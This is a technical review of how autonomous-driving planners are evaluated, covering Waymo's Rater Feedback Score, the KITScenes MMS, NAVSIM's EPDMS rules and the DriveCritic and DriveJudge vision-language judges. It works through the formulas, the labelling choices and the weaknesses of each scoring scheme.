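This comparison is partly circular, because Gemini also helped choose the clips. If Gemini rates a horse on a motorway as very unusual, it may both select such clips and score them highly. It may also miss the same events both times, such as a subtle misunderstanding between two drivers at a junction. Spotlight is only one of eleven categories, and people reviewed the clips, so the circularity probably does not explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by leaving out the Spotlight clips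 or using a model from another company.

The rating also does not measure frequency. The prompt defined its levels of rarity by complexity and risk as well as unusual features, so a busy junction can score highly even if the car crosses one like it every day. A model given a single clip cannot count how often such a scene occurs. The mileage figures are better evidence of rarity, even though the recall is unknown.

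### How people graded the driving

Raters first watched a whole clip and chose its critical moment, when the car had to make an important decision. Their instructions were to find the earliest frame that showed the event, but also to pick one in which the car had already begun to respond, for example by starting to brake.

This second condition may make the test easier. A planner receives the car's movements over the previous four seconds, so it may be able to infer that the car is braking without recognising why. Xu and colleagues mention that on nuScenes, an older dataset, planners can do well by extrapolating the car's past motion without camera images. They do not report trying this on WOD-E2E.

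Next, a motion-prediction model such as Waymo's Wayformer generated up to 64 possible trajectories for the five seconds after the critical moment. Software sorted them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and picked a varied set, usually fewer than 12. From these, raters chose three, including at least one good trajectory and others that represented different and possibly worse decisions. If no trajectory in the set turned around in front of a burning vehicle, for example, raters could not choose that manoeuvre, even if it was the best one.

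Each trajectory started with 10 points, and raters made deductions under five criteria:

| Criterion | What raters looked for | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality | Breaches of traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Late responses to events | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary or excessive braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes and overreactions | 1 |

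Deductions add up, so raters could take off more for a trajectory with several faults. Taken literally, the rubric is lenient about danger. A trajectory that hits a cyclist but has no other fault would score 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. In practice, a collision would usually also involve a late reaction or a breach of the law, which would lower the score to 6 or 4. But Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so an unsafe one could still meet their threshold.

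Raters could also see what other road users did in the seconds after the critical moment. This helped them spot collisions, but it gave them information that a driver would not have. A rater may consider a trajectory safe if it passes a parked lorry at speed and nobody stepped out in the recording. Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters gave the same trajectory similar scores.

### From three grades to a score

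The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a planner's trajectory with the three graded ones. It measures how far the planned position is from each graded trajectory at three and five seconds, both along the direction of travel (longitudinal error) and to the side (lateral error). A plan within set limits of a graded trajectory receives that trajectory's full grade, and the score falls quickly outside those limits.

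The limits depend on the graded trajectory's initial speed $v$, in metres per second:

$\text{scale}(v) = \min\left(1,\ 0.5 + \frac{\max(v - 1.4,\ 0)}{19.2}\right)$

The scale is 0.5 up to 1.4 metres per second and then rises steadily until it reaches 1 at 11 metres per second. At three seconds, the longitudinal limit $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ is 4.0 metres times this scale and the lateral limit $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ is 1.0 metre times it. At five seconds, the base values are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. If $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's errors relative to graded trajectory $i$ at time $t$, the larger error as a multiple of its limit is

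$d_i(t) = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$

With $s_i$ as the grade of trajectory $i$, the score is

$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4,\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{3,5\}} \max_i \left[ s_i \times 0.1^{\max(d_i(t)-1,\,0)} \right]\right)$

For example, suppose the best match is a trajectory with a grade of 8 and an initial speed of 6.2 metres per second, about 14 miles per hour. The scale is 0.75, so the longitudinal limits are 3.0 metres at three seconds and 5.4 metres at five. The plan stays close to the trajectory laterally, but is 3.6 metres ahead of it at three seconds and 5.4 metres ahead at five. At three seconds, the error is 1.2 times the limit, so the score is

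$8 \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 5.05$

At five seconds, the error is exactly at the limit, so the plan keeps the full 8. The average of the two scores is about 6.5.

The limits are generous along the direction of travel. At 25 miles per hour, a plan can be four metres too far forward after three seconds without losing points. If the best trajectory stops two metres before a crossing, a plan that stops two metres into it still gets the full score. Waymo made the longitudinal limits four times as large as those in an earlier metric because depth is hard to judge from camera images. This allowance is fair to the contestants, but a real car that misjudges its stopping point by four metres may hit someone.

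Published versions of the formula also differ. Xu and colleagues use the highest score a plan gets against any of the three trajectories, while the version on Waymo's contest page uses the plan's score against the closest trajectory. If a plan is within the limits of two trajectories, graded 10 and 5, but is closer to the one graded 5, it scores 10 under the first version and 5 under the second.

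*NTR* (2026), which presents a new planner, also uses the closest trajectory, but applies the minimum score of 4 separately at three and five seconds. Suppose a plan's error relative to a trajectory graded 8 is twice the limit at three seconds but within the limit at five. The plan scores 0.8 at three seconds and 8 at five. Xu and colleagues' formula averages these to 4.4, while the version in *NTR* first raises the 0.8 to 4, which brings the average to 6. Waymo calculates the leaderboard scores itself, so the difference matters mainly when researchers use their own code to score validation clips.

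### Why a crash and a sensible manoeuvre can both score 4

The score has a minimum of 4 because three graded trajectories cannot cover every reasonable response, and a good plan that matches none of them would otherwise risk an unfair score near zero. But the formula does not account for what the plan might hit. A plan far from all three graded trajectories scores 4 whether it drives into a parked car or pulls safely onto an empty verge that the raters did not consider.

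Scores fall to the minimum quickly. In the example above, a plan whose error is 1.3 times the limit at both times drops from 8 to 4. Laterally, that error is about 1.0 metre at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five. A planner gets the same 4 whether it gives a cyclist that much more room than the graded trajectory or that much less.

The minimum score of 4 also causes a problem when a trajectory has a lower grade. *SUV* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the minimum applies only if the plan is not within any single graded trajectory's limits at both times. A plan that closely follows a trajectory graded 2 therefore scores 2, while a plan unlike any graded trajectory scores 4, however dangerous it is. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the minimum applies to every plan, so both plans score 4 and the low grade has no effect.

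Because of the minimum, the average score also doesn't reflect how serious the failures are. A planner that matches a trajectory graded 9 in four-fifths of the scenes and gets the minimum of 4 in the rest averages 8.0, whether its choices in those remaining scenes are harmless alternatives or lead to fatal crashes.

Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem in nuReasoning by checking plans for collisions directly. Their planning score is

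$\text{NPS} = s_{\text{NC}}\, s_{\text{DA}}\,(0.3\, s_{\text{EP}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{Comf}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{HL}})$

where $s_{\text{NC}}$ covers collisions that are the planner's fault, $s_{\text{DA}}$ staying on the drivable area, $s_{\text{EP}}$ progress, $s_{\text{Comf}}$ comfort and $s_{\text{HL}}$ similarity to the recorded driver. The first two multiply everything else, so a zero for either makes the whole score zero. This works only if the dataset records the position and movement of everything that the car could hit, which is difficult for a flock of birds. A model that judges each plan in the context of its scene might avoid both problems, though its judgement would need checking too.

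### Does a higher score mean better driving?

Xu and colleagues tested the score by making changes that they expected to improve a simple planner, NaiveEMMA. On an internal set of long-tail scenes, the starting version scored 7.14. Training on WOD-E2E raised this to 7.22, using several cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several trajectories instead of one raised it to 7.39. This is weak evidence for the score, since it holds only if each change made the planner drive better. The total rise is also only 0.25 points, and they give no margin of error.

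Xu and colleagues also compared RFS with average displacement error (ADE) for 19 planners on the public leaderboard. Planners with a lower ADE tended to have a higher RFS, but the relation was weak. One planner, WayNet, was among the best on ADE but had a much lower RFS than most others. Xu and colleagues say this confirms the need for RFS, but the disagreement between the two measures does not show which is right.

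A later experiment, in the supplement by Xu and colleagues, gives better evidence. A simulated car followed the graded trajectories in Waymax, Waymo's simulator, while other road users reacted to it. The simulator measured progress, collisions, leaving the road and other failures. The trajectory with the best RFS also did best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE. Guessing among the three trajectories would match the simulator about a third of the time.

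This result supports the human grades more than the rest of the formula. The simulated car followed trajectories that people had graded, so the experiment did not test how the formula scores a plan that matches none of them. The falling score outside the limits and the minimum of 4 therefore remain largely untested. Some of the 18% disagreement may also come from the simulator, which counts leaving the road as a failure even when a rater might consider it the safest choice.

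### Results on the leaderboard

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but researchers can still submit planners to the leaderboard. The overall RFS is an average over the eleven scene categories, so a category with few clips counts as much as one with many. Waymo breaks ties by ADE, measured from the highest-graded trajectory.

Yuan and colleagues report a test score of 7.94 for SUV, a planner that predicts how the scene will look over the next few seconds. They also list results for five other planners. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a score of 7.74 for another new planner.

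| Planner | RFS | ADE over five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SUV | 7.94 | 2.90 m |
| Poutine-Base | 7.91 | 2.94 m |
| IRL-VLA | 7.89 | 2.82 m |
| Fast-dDrive | 7.82 | 2.91 m |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 m |
| Streaming Intent | 7.74 | 2.81 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m |

The correlation between ADE and the human-rated score is weak here too, at about −0.3 across all seven. Streaming Intent has the lowest ADE of the seven but one of the lowest scores.

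None of these planners beats the full version of Poutine, which was trained with RFS as its reward and scored 7.986 in Xu and colleagues' 2025 results. The top scores have therefore changed little in a year, at least among these published planners. Progress on rare situations may have been slow, or the score may no longer separate good planners well. If the best available grade in a typical scene is 8 or 9, a planner can't average much above 8.

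The small gaps may also be due to chance. If a planner scores 9 in four-fifths of scenes and 4 in the rest, its scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 1,505 test clips, that gives its average score a standard error of about 0.05, and weighting the categories equally probably makes the error larger. SUV leads Poutine-Base by only 0.03.

Validation scores are even noisier. Streaming Intent scored 7.96 on 438 validation clips, ahead of an earlier planner's 7.91, but only 7.74 on the test set. Researchers also do not all use the same validation clips. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026), in which planners propose 16 trajectories and a second model chooses among them, uses 456 graded frames.

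### A score with explicit crashes: KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, present the KITScenes LongTail dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. The dataset has 1,000 nine-second scenes from two years of driving in south-west Germany, and it gives crashes their own score. The team planned routes through many construction zones and junctions and selected rare events such as accidents, road closures and bad weather.

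Wagner and colleagues also used frequency to define the long tail. In nuScenes, about 88% of scenes are in daylight, and about 90% of manoeuvres are going straight or making an ordinary turn. They therefore count driving at night and overtaking at over 100 kilometres per hour as long-tail driving. This definition is much broader than Waymo's, since night driving is far more common than one event in 3,000.

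Every scene has three reference trajectories, each from one of five categories with a fixed score. Driving like the recorded expert scores 10, the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4. Leaving the road without crashing scores 1, and crashing scores 0. A plan in the first three categories loses a point if it is much jerkier than the reference and another if it is more winding.

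The multi-maneuver score (MMS) depends on how closely a plan matches its nearest reference. If $d$ is the plan's error and $\lambda$ the limit in the same direction, the similarity beyond the limit is

$\text{sim} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$

and the lower of the longitudinal and lateral values counts. A plan with an error 1.25 times the limit has a similarity of 0.75, so if its nearest reference is the wrong-speed trajectory, it scores $0.75 \times 7 = 5.25$. A plan with a similarity of at least 0.4 to a crash or an off-road trajectory receives that trajectory's 0 or 1. A plan that matches nothing gets 3.5, minus any comfort deductions. A plan that is inconsistent with the car's current motion gets 0.

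This is better than RFS at penalising a crash that someone drew in advance. But a plan that crashes in another way can still get 3.5, and so can a sensible manoeuvre without a reference. The fixed categories also allow less judgement. Driving 20% slower than the expert scores 7 even if it would be safer, and leaving the road scores 1 even if it avoids a collision.

Wagner and colleagues compared MMS with closed-loop results in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test. They recorded one planner's driving there, labelled reference trajectories for it and calculated its MMS. MMS had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulator's driving score. The distance from the expert's trajectory had a correlation of −0.45, which is expected to be negative because a larger distance is worse. They call MMS a good approximation of closed-loop simulation, which is generous because a correlation of 0.59 means that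 MMS accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the driving score.

The best model Wagner and colleagues tested, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06 out of 10. Even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 after they reduced them to simple steering and speed commands and had a model of the car carry them out. They interpret typical averages of 3 to 5 as a sign that plans had the wrong speed or manoeuvre. But five of the seven driving models compared, including Alpamayo 2, had a median of exactly 3.5, the score for a plan that matches none of the references. For much of the test, then, MMS probably shows only that a plan was unlike the references, not whether it was safe.

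Many of these models generate written reasoning before they plan a trajectory, and Wagner and colleagues checked whether the trajectory follows it. They used a small language model to identify the steering and speed changes described in each text, then compared these with the planned trajectory. The two fully agreed in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the written actions gave a higher MMS than the model's own trajectory.

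Alpamayo 2 was one of the two exceptions. Its plans fully agreed with its reasoning in 14% of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of the model that produces the trajectory, its average score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10. A critic's grades for this planner's written explanations would therefore reveal little about how the car was going to drive.

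## DriveCritic and DriveJudge: models that judge driving in context

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score works only in scenes where people have graded trajectories by hand. Fixed rules take much less work, because a program can apply them to any trajectory in any scene with labelled lanes and road users. But they cannot distinguish a careless drift out of the lane from a sensible move around a parked van. DriveCritic (2025) and DriveJudge (2026) try to make such distinctions with a vision-language model (VLM). Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA worked on both, and the two teams overlap.

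### How EPDMS scores a trajectory

The rules belong to NAVSIM, a public benchmark for planners, and their combined result is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the official version. A program moves the car along the planner's four-second trajectory on a map of the scene and runs nine checks:

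| Check | What it measures | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions that are the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplies |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | multiplies |
| DDC | Keeping out of oncoming lanes | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplies |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 | multiplies |
| EP | Progress along the route | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| TTC | Time-to-collision | 0 or 1 | 5 |
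| LK | Lane-keeping | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| HC | Comfort, including the car's recent motion | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| EC | Consistency with the plan from a moment earlier | 0 or 1 | 2 |

$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$

A trajectory that runs a red light therefore scores 0, no matter how smooth it is. Leaving the lane lowers the score by at most two sixteenths, unless the car also enters an oncoming lane.

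The lane-keeping check fails a trajectory that stays more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre for more than two seconds. *CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a new planner, notes that the check skips junctions. The progress check divides the distance the car covers by the distance PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, would cover, and caps the result at 1.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane. Trajectory A moves 0.8 metres to the left for three seconds and passes it, with full marks for progress and 0 for lane-keeping. Trajectory B stays in the lane behind the van and gets 0.7 for progress. Both get 1 on everything else:

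$A = \frac{5+5+0+2+2}{16} = 0.875 \qquad B = \frac{3.5+5+2+2+2}{16} \approx 0.906$

The rules score waiting behind the van higher than leaving the lane. With these weights, leaving the lane would score higher only if it raised the progress score by more than 0.4.

### Where expert drivers lose points

Trained operators drove the cars that recorded NAVSIM's data, so a good formula should give their driving a nearly perfect score. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the human trajectories with the formula. The average was 0.92 on the training recordings and 0.90 on the test ones. The scores for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and time-to-collision were all 1.00. The lowest were for progress (0.88 and 0.87) and lane-keeping (0.90 and 0.87).

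Song and colleagues found that the drivers in the low-scoring scenes often had a good reason for driving as they did. Some had moved over slightly to get past something, and others had slowed down out of caution.

Lane-keeping accounts for less of the shortfall than this suggests. On the test recordings, progress lowers the average score by about 4 points out of 100, traffic lights by nearly 3 and lane-keeping by fewer than 2. Traffic lights have that much effect despite an average score of 0.97 because the rest of the score is multiplied by the result of that check. Trained drivers are unlikely to run that many red lights, so some of those failures are probably labelling errors. Lane-keeping matters more in individual scenes, where a failure lowers the score by 12.5 points and can reverse the ranking of two trajectories.

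### Excusing whatever the recorded driver did

Song and colleagues tested the formula without a filter that the official version includes. If the recorded human driver scores 0 on a check, the filter ignores that violation for every trajectory in the scene. Cao and colleagues introduced the filter for cases such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

If the recorded driver pulled out around the van, A's lane-keeping score becomes 1 and its total rises from 0.875 to 1.0, while B stays at 0.906, so the official EPDMS already ranks the two correctly in the motivating case. With the filter, the human drivers' average on the test recordings would rise to about 0.96. Nearly all of the remaining shortfall would be in the progress score, where a driver seldom gets exactly 0.

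The filter is crude. A planner that safely passes the van still loses its lane-keeping points if the recorded driver waited behind it. If the driver pulled out, the filter also excuses every other departure from the lane. Cao and colleagues warn that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how much the filter excuses. They examined training labels for GTRS-Dense, a planner that scores 16,384 candidate trajectories in each scene and picks one. The human driver failed lane-keeping in 9,982 of 103,288 scenes. In a typical one of these scenes, 14,391 of the candidates also failed, and the filter marked them all as passing. The excused trajectories typically reached about six metres from the lane centre at their farthest point. If the human driver moved over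 by 60 centimetres to give a cyclist room, the filter can excuse a trajectory that ends up almost two lanes away, although the other checks still apply to it.

A model trained on these labels learns less about lane-keeping in exactly these scenes. Guo and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of real positives that a model finds against its rate of false alarms, as the threshold for a flag changes. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one good example and one bad one at random, and the AUC is the chance that the model scores the good one higher, with a tie counting as half:

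$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{good}} > S_{\text{bad}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{good}} = S_{\text{bad}})$

Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. GTRS-Dense's lane-keeping scores had an AUC of about 98 in scenes without the excuse and 71 in comparable scenes with it. Brief further training on the original labels raised the AUC in scenes with the excuse by 11 to 13 points more than the same training on the excused labels did.

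EPDMS scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores computed with evaluation code that predates a fix to the human filter. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a standard numerical library can change the result.

### DriveCritic: choosing between two trajectories

DriveCritic takes two trajectories for the same scene and picks the better one, rather than scoring each trajectory. Song and colleagues chose this format because no accepted scale exists for grading fine trade-offs, such as how much lane departure to accept for a given amount of progress.

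The dataset contains 5,730 trajectory pairs of two kinds, built from NAVSIM. Each pair matches the recorded human trajectory with one from a large fixed set.

In a lane-and-progress pair, one trajectory stays in its lane and the other leaves it but gets further, as with the van. The human usually left the lane. To stop a model from learning that leaving the lane is always right, Song and colleagues added pairs in which the human stayed in the lane and the alternative left it.

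In a progress-only pair, both trajectories pass every other check, but the human's trajectory makes clearly less progress. The model has to decide whether the human was sensibly cautious or needlessly slow.

| Kind of pair | Training pairs | Test pairs | Human trajectory preferred in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and progress | 2,626 | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 1,938 | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |

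The model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with seven billion parameters. It receives a view from three front-facing cameras, a top-down map with both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS scores for progress and lane-keeping.

Training had two stages. First, GPT-5 received 1,100 pairs with the preferred answer for each and wrote reasoning that led to that answer, and the smaller model learned to imitate the reasoning. Then reinforcement learning rewarded the model for picking the preferred trajectory and for using the required format. Before training, the model agreed with the human preference in 48.0% of test pairs. The first stage raised agreement to 64.5%, and the second raised it to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it slightly, to 46.4%.

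EPDMS agreed with the human preference in only 41.4% of pairs. In the progress-only pairs, nothing else differs, so EPDMS always scores the faster trajectory higher, which matched the human preference in 199 of 503 pairs. Song and colleagues collected these pairs because EPDMS seemed to misjudge scenes like them, so the 41.4% shows that the rules fail in such scenes, but not that they do worse than chance in general.

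### How good are DriveCritic's labels?

The main author, who also designed the test, labelled the whole test set alone, so the 76.0% is agreement with one person. Song and colleagues describe this annotator as an expert with over five years of research experience in the field, and they checked the labels against a written guideline. They did not measure whether a second person would agree, which they list as a limitation.

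Other researchers have involved more people. For *CHOP* (2026), a dataset of preferences about robot navigation, two of eight annotators labelled each scene independently. Its developers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction would matter for DriveCritic. Two people who each picked the human trajectory 78% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would agree on about 66% of pairs. If they agreed on 80%, kappa would be only about 0.41. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) went further in the number of people, with 21 participants, but they compared trajectories in only seven scenarios.

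#### Picking the human every time

The annotator preferred the human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%. A rule that always picked the human trajectory would therefore have matched the annotator's choice more often than DriveCritic, which scored 76.0%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model's input doesn't identify the human trajectory, and the team assigned the labels A and B at random.

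However, the model can partly infer which trajectory is the human's. In a progress-only pair, the human always has the lower progress score, because Song and colleagues selected the pairs that way, and the model receives those scores. In the other pairs, it might distinguish the shape of a real drive from that of a trajectory taken from a fixed set. Song and colleagues did not test whether the model uses such cues. They could have included pairs in which neither trajectory came from the human driver, where recognising the human would not help.

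The training labels encourage the shortcut. For all 2,626 lane-and-progress training pairs, the team assumed that the human trajectory was better. GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs using instructions based on the annotation guideline, and its answers matched the annotator's in 82% of test pairs of the same kind. If both methods were as accurate on the training set as on the test set, about one training label in eight is wrong.

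#### Swapping A and B

Song and colleagues also swapped the order of the two trajectories and ran the model again. Its accuracy barely changed, at 76.5%, but it gave a consistent answer in only 81.8% of pairs. In the other 18.2%, its choice changed with the order, so it was right in exactly one of the two orders. It was therefore right in both orders in about 67% of pairs and wrong in both in about 15%. A developer could run every pair in both orders and send the inconsistent ones to a person, which would take little effort and remove some of the guesswork.

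DriveCritic's input also covers a single moment rather than a video. Song and colleagues note that this can cause mistakes, for example when a traffic light is changing.

### DriveJudge: deciding which rules apply

Comparing trajectories in pairs is awkward for a developer who wants to score just one or rank thousands. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) returns to giving each trajectory a score between 0 and 1. A VLM decides which rules make sense in the scene, and exact functions calculate how well the trajectory follows them. VLMs are poor at estimating precise distances, but the functions can measure a gap to the centimetre if the labels are right.

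The VLM receives four frames, each with a front camera view and a top-down map, and both show the trajectory. For each of seven rules it must answer "Useful" or "Questionable". The rules are the EPDMS checks for collisions, drivable area, driving direction, progress, time-to-collision and lane-keeping, plus one for comfort. For each rule $m$, let $s_m$ be its score, $w_m$ its weight, and $g_m$ the gate, which is 1 if the VLM keeps the rule and 0 if it switches it off. The full score is

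$S = \prod_{m \in \text{pen}} \bigl(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\bigr) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{avg}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{avg}} g_m w_m}$

where "pen" contains collisions, drivable area and driving direction, and "avg" contains the other four. When the VLM switches off a rule in the first group, its factor becomes 1. When it switches off one in the second group, the rule drops out of the average.

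The two trajectories around the van show the effect. The EPDMS weights are 5 for progress, 5 for time-to-collision and 2 for lane-keeping, and we assume a weight of 2 for comfort. With every rule on, A scores $12/14 \approx 0.86$ and B scores $12.5/14 \approx 0.89$, so waiting wins again. If the VLM switches off lane-keeping, A scores $12/12 = 1$ and B scores $10.5/12 \approx 0.88$. Passing the van now wins, and an engineer can see exactly which rule changed the result.

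If the car has to cross into the oncoming lane, the VLM must also switch off the driving-direction rule, which could otherwise reduce the score to 0. In one published example, the car enters the oncoming lane to avoid roadworks. EPDMS penalises this heavily, while DriveJudge gives it a score of 1.00.

#### What if the collision check is off?

The same mechanism can give a high score to a trajectory that crashes. Suppose a trajectory hits a cyclist but otherwise makes good, smooth progress in its lane. It gets 0 for collisions and 0 for time-to-collision, and the total should be 0. If the VLM wrongly switches off the collision rule, the score becomes $9/14$, or about 0.64. If it also switches off time-to-collision, the score rises to 1, the maximum.

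Sun and colleagues tell the VLM in the prompt that both checks "should always be critical" when other road users or obstacles are visible. The formula does not enforce this, so the VLM can still answer "Questionable", and they do not report how often it does. They could fix both gates at 1, so that no judgement about context could excuse a collision. This would cause some false alarms in scenes where a badly placed label makes the car appear to touch something.

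DriveJudge's seven rules also omit traffic lights, which EPDMS includes. Sun and colleagues show a clip of a car running a red light as an example of driving their annotators rejected. If the car hits nothing and stays in its lane, none of the rules measures what it did wrong, whichever gates are chosen.

### How DriveJudge's training labels are inferred

Sun and colleagues had no labels showing which rules applied in which scene. They searched NVIDIA's public collection of over 300,000 driving clips for segments in which human driving scored badly on the rules. Annotators watched 10,732 of these segments and judged only whether the driving was reasonable in context. The team then cut the segments into 33,577 two-second clips, of which 15.3% showed unreasonable driving.

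They then inferred the gates. If annotators considered a clip reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the label for that rule is "off". In every other case the label is "on":

$g_m = 0 \ \text{ if the driving was reasonable and } s_m < \tau_m, \quad \text{otherwise } g_m = 1$

where $\tau_m$ is a threshold for each rule, for example 0.5 for progress and 0.7 for lane-keeping. If a driver brakes hard for a child and gets 0.3 for progress, the label switches off the progress rule. If annotators disliked the driving, every rule stays on, including any that have nothing to do with the fault.

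The VLM is instructed to judge only whether a rule is useful in the scene, not whether the car broke it. But the labels depend on the annotators' verdict on the driving, so to predict them well, the VLM has to judge for itself whether the manoeuvre was reasonable. The functions do the arithmetic exactly, but the most important decision still depends on the VLM's opinion.

Because the threshold for the collision rule is 0.9, the labels teach the VLM to switch the rule off when a reasonable clip has a calculated collision. That makes sense for recorded driving, where the car probably didn't hit anything and the "collision" is an error in the labels. But nobody has driven a planner's trajectory, so a calculated collision may be real, and a VLM that learned to dismiss collisions in recordings might dismiss it too.

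Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds that made the final scores agree best with the annotators. Even with these ideal gates, the score classified only 93.8% of clips correctly. If all the remaining errors are bad clips that no rule catches, the rules miss about 40% of the bad driving in the dataset, probably including red-light running. A better VLM would not help with these clips, but more rules might.

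### Telling good driving from bad

The first test uses 1,083 clips of human driving, 23.3% of which show bad driving. Each judge scores every clip, and a clip passes if its score is above a threshold. The table gives accuracy at a threshold of 0.7, the AUC, and average precision on bad driving.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision on bad driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.00% | 50.00 | 23.3 |
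| EPDMS | 66.94% | 57.67 | 26.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.73% | 56.61 | 26.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.71% | 48.59 | 23.65 |
| Trained classifier without a VLM | 77.01% | 58.39 | 33.28 |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 80.97% | 77.95 | 58.31 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 80.89% | 78.90 | 59.04 |

Average precision is calculated from a list of the clips, ordered from lowest score to highest. Each bad clip gets a percentage, the share of clips up to and including it that are bad, and average precision is the mean of these percentages. A random order gives about 23.3, the percentage of bad clips in the test.

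Accuracy is misleading here, because a judge that approved every clip would be right 76.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 has almost the same accuracy, 76.71%, and its AUC is slightly below chance, so it probably gave nearly every clip a high score.

DriveJudge is clearly better than the alternatives. It ranks a good clip above a bad one about four times out of five. Developers could use it to choose which clips people should watch first, but one wrong ordering in five is too many to use it without human review. Its precision would also be lower in ordinary driving, where far fewer than 23.3% of clips are bad.

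The test puts EPDMS at a disadvantage because it consists of driving that EPDMS's own rules had already marked down. In the official version of EPDMS, the filter would compare each human trajectory with itself and excuse every 0, so that version cannot detect bad human driving. Neither can average displacement error (ADE), which treats the recorded trajectory as the right answer.

#### What the exact functions add

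Sun and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures are AUC on the same clips, using the smaller DriveJudge model.

| | VLM gives a score directly | VLM chooses rules for exact functions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.06 | 56.13 |
| After training | 68.67 | 77.95 |

The functions add about 6 points without training and 9 points with it. Training adds more, about 19 points without the functions and 22 with them, so the annotators' labels contribute at least as much as the geometry. The functions didn't help when a simple classifier chose the rules instead of a VLM. The AUC was then 55.11, compared with 58.39 when the classifier judged the clips directly.

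The VLM also needs the map. Without the top-down view, the AUC of the untrained version fell from 56.13 to 52.39.

### The preference test, and the pairs that disappeared

Sun and colleagues' second test uses DriveCritic's trajectory pairs. DriveJudge scores both trajectories in a pair, and the one with the higher score counts as its choice. The larger DriveJudge model agreed with the human preference in 82.83% of pairs, compared with 76.33% for DriveCritic, even though DriveCritic was built for this task.

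Sun and colleagues reduced the original test set from 1,166 pairs to 862 by removing pairs they considered ambiguous, such as one trajectory that creeps forward and another that stays still. They argue that forcing a preference between two equally good options only adds noise, which is reasonable in principle.

The published numbers indicate which pairs the team removed. ADE always picks the human trajectory, because its distance from itself is zero, so ADE's accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory. On the reduced set that accuracy is 70.53%, or 608 of 862 pairs. The original set had 912 pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory, which is 304 more. The team also removed 304 pairs in total, so unless it changed some labels as well, the annotator had preferred the human trajectory in every removed pair.

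Song and colleagues' count of progress-only pairs that the human won was also 304. EPDMS gets all of those pairs wrong, and its results fit the same explanation. It judged about 483 pairs correctly in the original set and about 487 in the reduced set, so removing a quarter of the test did not reduce its number of correct answers.

If the 304 pairs are the same ones, the reduced test contains no progress-only pair in which the slower trajectory is better, so a judge that always chose the faster of two lane-keeping trajectories would be right every time. A judge that cannot recognise justified caution will reward a planner for hurrying, and justified caution was one of the two situations that led Song and colleagues to build the dataset.

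The cut also makes the two judges harder to compare. Sun and colleagues filtered the training pairs in the same way, from 4,564 to 3,597, and trained DriveJudge on those that remained. DriveCritic's original training had also included pairs of the kind they discarded. DriveJudge's lead of 56 pairs is too large to attribute to luck, but some of it may come from training that matched the test more closely.

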